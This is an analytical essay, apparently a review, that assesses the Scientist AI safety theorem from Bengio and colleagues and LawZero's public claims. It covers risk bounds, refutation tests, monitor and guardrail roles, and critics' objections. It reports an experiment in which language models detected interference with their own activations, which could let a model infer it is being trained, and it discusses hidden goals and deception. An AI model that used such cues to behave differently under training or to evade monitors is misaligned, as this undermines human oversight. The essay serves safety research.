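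The proof is short. In every band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The average over the bands is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell. The proof takes these two limits as premises and leaves open whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

Both numbers matter. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. But accurate predictors are also a tiny share of that space, and training still produces them. C_bad accounts for the possibility that training produces dangerous predictors too. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because training doesn't directly select for dangerous predictors, so it could only drift toward them by accident.

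Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small using the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. They suppose that the chatbot could severely harm 100 healthy users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the 1% is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

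The figure means very little unless the errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 underrates every harm that builds up slowly. Such a predictor will approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason, so at least one predictor in 1,000 is dangerous. Sorting predictors by loss can't reduce this, because the share of dangerous predictors in the worst band is never below the average. In the experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Errors within a single model should be even more closely linked.

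Ignorance could also produce all 10,000 errors. An untrained predictor that answers 50% to everything gives the harm the same chance whether or not the chatbot's message goes out, so the guardrail lets every message through. If the chatbot is harmful, most untrained predictors could count as dangerous, and R_shell could be close to one.

Bengio and colleagues limit the theorem to harms that are unlikely to happen by chance. That may exclude this case, but if so, it also excludes many of the harms a guardrail is meant to prevent. A more detailed bound in their appendix treats each band separately, so the bound could still be small once training had moved well past ignorance. That bound depends on how common dangerous predictors are at low loss, which nobody has measured.

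### What Bengio and colleagues concede

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps. They write that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, and they describe contextualization "solely at the level of requirements", without a finished algorithm. They exclude misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, attacks through hostile queries, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They also leave open what happens when several predictors interact.

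The theorems measure danger by the posterior's forecasts, not by what actually happens. If the data contain no hint that a new chemical is poisonous, a predictor that recommends the chemical doesn't count as dangerous under this definition. According to the paper, the theorems don't settle whether the data reveal the hazards that matter.

Even a perfect predictor would need an adequate guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues have to assume. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but small risks can add up across answers. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 1% and the increases compounded, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds by about 20,000. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to later work.

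Bengio and colleagues also express consequence invariance as a mathematical symmetry, which offers limited protection. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. If the two directions are interchangeable beforehand, the predictor has to treat them as mirror images. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from every position, because it would have to steer equally hard toward −5 from the mirrored positions. But it could steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. They don't work out how many real harms have a suitable mirror image, and they accept that this symmetry is hard to test from a system's behavior.

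Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result that does not involve C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the guardrail is adequate for the posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit. However, this result does not guarantee the safety of any particular system someone could build.

### What would count against the claim

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would create many predictors from random starting weights, run many separate trainings, and sort the results by loss. They would then attack predictors in narrow bands, especially the bands where training tends to end up. If they found many dangerous predictors in one band, the claim would be false. The paper acknowledges that finding none would not certify the claim.

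The protocol doesn't yet give values for "small" and "many", and until LawZero commits to them, it can interpret almost any result as a pass. Suppose it registered the claim that R_shell is at most one in a million. A random sample of 1,000 predictors from one band would then contain a dangerous one at most about 0.1% of the time, so finding even one would be strong evidence against the claim. By the rule of three, supporting the claim would take a random sample of about three million predictors with no dangerous ones, and that would cover only one band. The sample must be random, because a deliberate search can show that dangerous predictors exist but not how common they are.

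Random sampling is hard for the bands that matter most, because a network with random weights almost never has a loss as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to sample rare energy levels. It might be easier to test the product of the two numbers by training many small predictors and counting the dangerous ones. Supporting a limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 training runs with no dangerous predictors, which is possible only for toy models. But if a few hundred runs produced several dangerous predictors, the limit would fail for those models, whichever of the two numbers was responsible. The experimenters should use a simulated world whose probabilities they know, because the definition of "dangerous" relies on a posterior that nobody can compute for the real world.

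The appendix contains another useful test, in which researchers would check whether they can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar loss using quantities that training responds to, such as gradients. If they can, training could favor the dangerous predictors by accident, and C_bad may be large.

The source labels can fail too. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor about the same claim in different forms, for instance as a fact and as something a person said, or in another language. If the predictor rated a claim as more likely to be true when more people repeated it, even though direct measurements contradicted them, that would count against the design. LawZero should publish the labeling software before any such test. Otherwise it could blame every failure on bad labels, and nobody could tell whether the system that failed was really a Scientist AI.

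### Experiments so far

LawZero's research page describes one experiment, on ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers blanked out part of a model's internal activity during one sentence, or added random noise to it, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out activity during training, so a model that detects this might work out that it is being trained. The experiment is good evidence about a problem that Scientist AI is supposed to solve, but it didn't test Scientist AI itself. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

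Researchers could run a cheap early experiment by retraining an existing language model with the new method, which Bengio and colleagues mention as a possible source of evidence. As with the hospital robots, they would need four versions to cover every combination of using or omitting labeled sources and rewards for results. If removing the rewards cut deception just as much with ordinary text as with labeled text, the labels would not be adding to that benefit. However, the theorem wouldn't cover any of these models, because they would all start from weights already trained to imitate people. If LawZero built its 2027 products that way to save money, the theorem wouldn't cover them either.

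### Outside criticism

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first full account of the Scientist AI design. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and predictors. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it rates highest.

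A defender of the approach replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends on the training signal. A system that learns over years to raise a company's stock price would almost certainly be a powerful agent, but a system whose feedback depends on its answers rather than their effects is much less likely to become one. The critic accepted this and called the direction promising, but still expected the safeguards to fail at superhuman ability.

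The defender seems right about the predictor itself. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, also treats agency as a matter of degree. But the chess example is a serious problem for the system as a whole. Another commenter pointed out that people will ask a predictor what code to put in a robot and then install the answer. The theorem doesn't cover that robot, which will act on the predictions even if the predictor has no goals.

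Another commenter worried that the safer training might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing might bring agency back. The commenter imagined choosing a network's weights at random until the network happened to have a low loss, and assumed that nobody would consider this safer than normal training. The theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare among the networks that such a search would find. Neither side has data on this, though Bengio and colleagues give an argument that such predictors are rare, while the commenter had only an intuition.

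*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also raises the concern that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. This concern is most plausible for agents that people might build with it, and the 2026 paper leaves those agents out.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| 2025 | 2026 | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An argument without equations | A theorem with two named quantities and a way to refute one of them | More testable |
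| The AI can make predictions as if it did not exist or had no influence | The AI takes the effects of its own predictions into account | More testable |
| The system is "trustworthy and safe by design" | One predictor is unlikely to become dangerous through hidden goals | Narrower |
| More computing power makes the system safer | One limit on the risk applies throughout training, and safety follows from accuracy only in the limit | Narrower |
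| The system can guard against unsafe agents | The safety of agents built on top is left for later | Narrower |

The second change fixes a real weakness, which is that a forecast for a world without the AI may be wrong in the world where people read it. Suppose that if the system publishes a 10% chance of a bank failing, depositors stay calm and 10% is correct, but if it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and 90% is correct. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor work out both cases, and code outside it chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the safer outcome. The code is then choosing between futures, but auditors can at least read its rule. Researchers could test this approach in small simulated worlds where forecasts affect events.

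The narrower claims are easier to believe, and Bengio and colleagues stated the limits before any test had failed. By Lakatos's standard, the revisions add new content, but no experiment has yet confirmed a new prediction about safety.

### Public descriptions

Rob Wiblin introduced an interview with Bengio, recorded in April 2026, by writing that Bengio believes he has found out how to make AI honest, "incapable of deception" and certain never to go rogue. Bengio was more careful in the interview, saying that the guarantee covers harm the AI does of its own accord, because of implicit or uncontrolled goals, but not harm by people who misuse it. He also said he was extending the design to agents with the same kind of guarantees. The July paper does not contain this extension, so the safety of agents will need a separate argument.

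LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. It adds that the case rests on assumptions and does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems. But it also quotes Iulian Serban, LawZero's head of research and development, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) likewise presents the safety case as support for an AI that will watch, judge and block other models.

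The theorem gives little support to using Scientist AI as a monitor. A monitor with no hidden goals can still fail to recognize an attack, and the theorem doesn't cover such mistakes. A company choosing a monitor needs to know how many attacks it catches and how often it blocks harmless work.

The press release also promises "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may hold for the predictor, since both properties depend on staying close to the posterior. But Bengio and colleagues want the system to withhold answers when it is too uncertain, so users may still have to give up some usefulness for safety.

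### How much credit it deserves now

The evidence is good enough to justify funding, because the mechanism is plausible and researchers can study much of what remains unknown in small models. Canada and Germany are paying for research that could show within a few years whether the source labels work and whether removing rewards for results reduces deception.

It also justifies limited safety credit. If auditors confirm that a training run used no rewards for results, they can record that the developer has removed one suspected cause of hidden goals. They can't yet say how much this lowers the risk, so they shouldn't record a figure such as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

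The evidence doesn't justify dropping any existing safeguard or skipping an outside evaluation. In the earlier example, a developer had to be 99.9% sure of a safety claim before removing a monitor against catastrophic network attacks. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for Scientist AI, because both numbers in the bound are unknown. A laboratory that adopts the predictor should therefore keep looking for signs of hidden goals.

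*AI Safety* recommends a more modest role for Scientist AI, as one component alongside independent verification and operational controls. LawZero's first guardrail could start in this role, running next to a company's existing monitors while outsiders record which attacks each one catches. If the guardrail catches attacks that the monitors miss, the company will have good reason to keep it, even if nobody learns how large R_shell and C_bad are.
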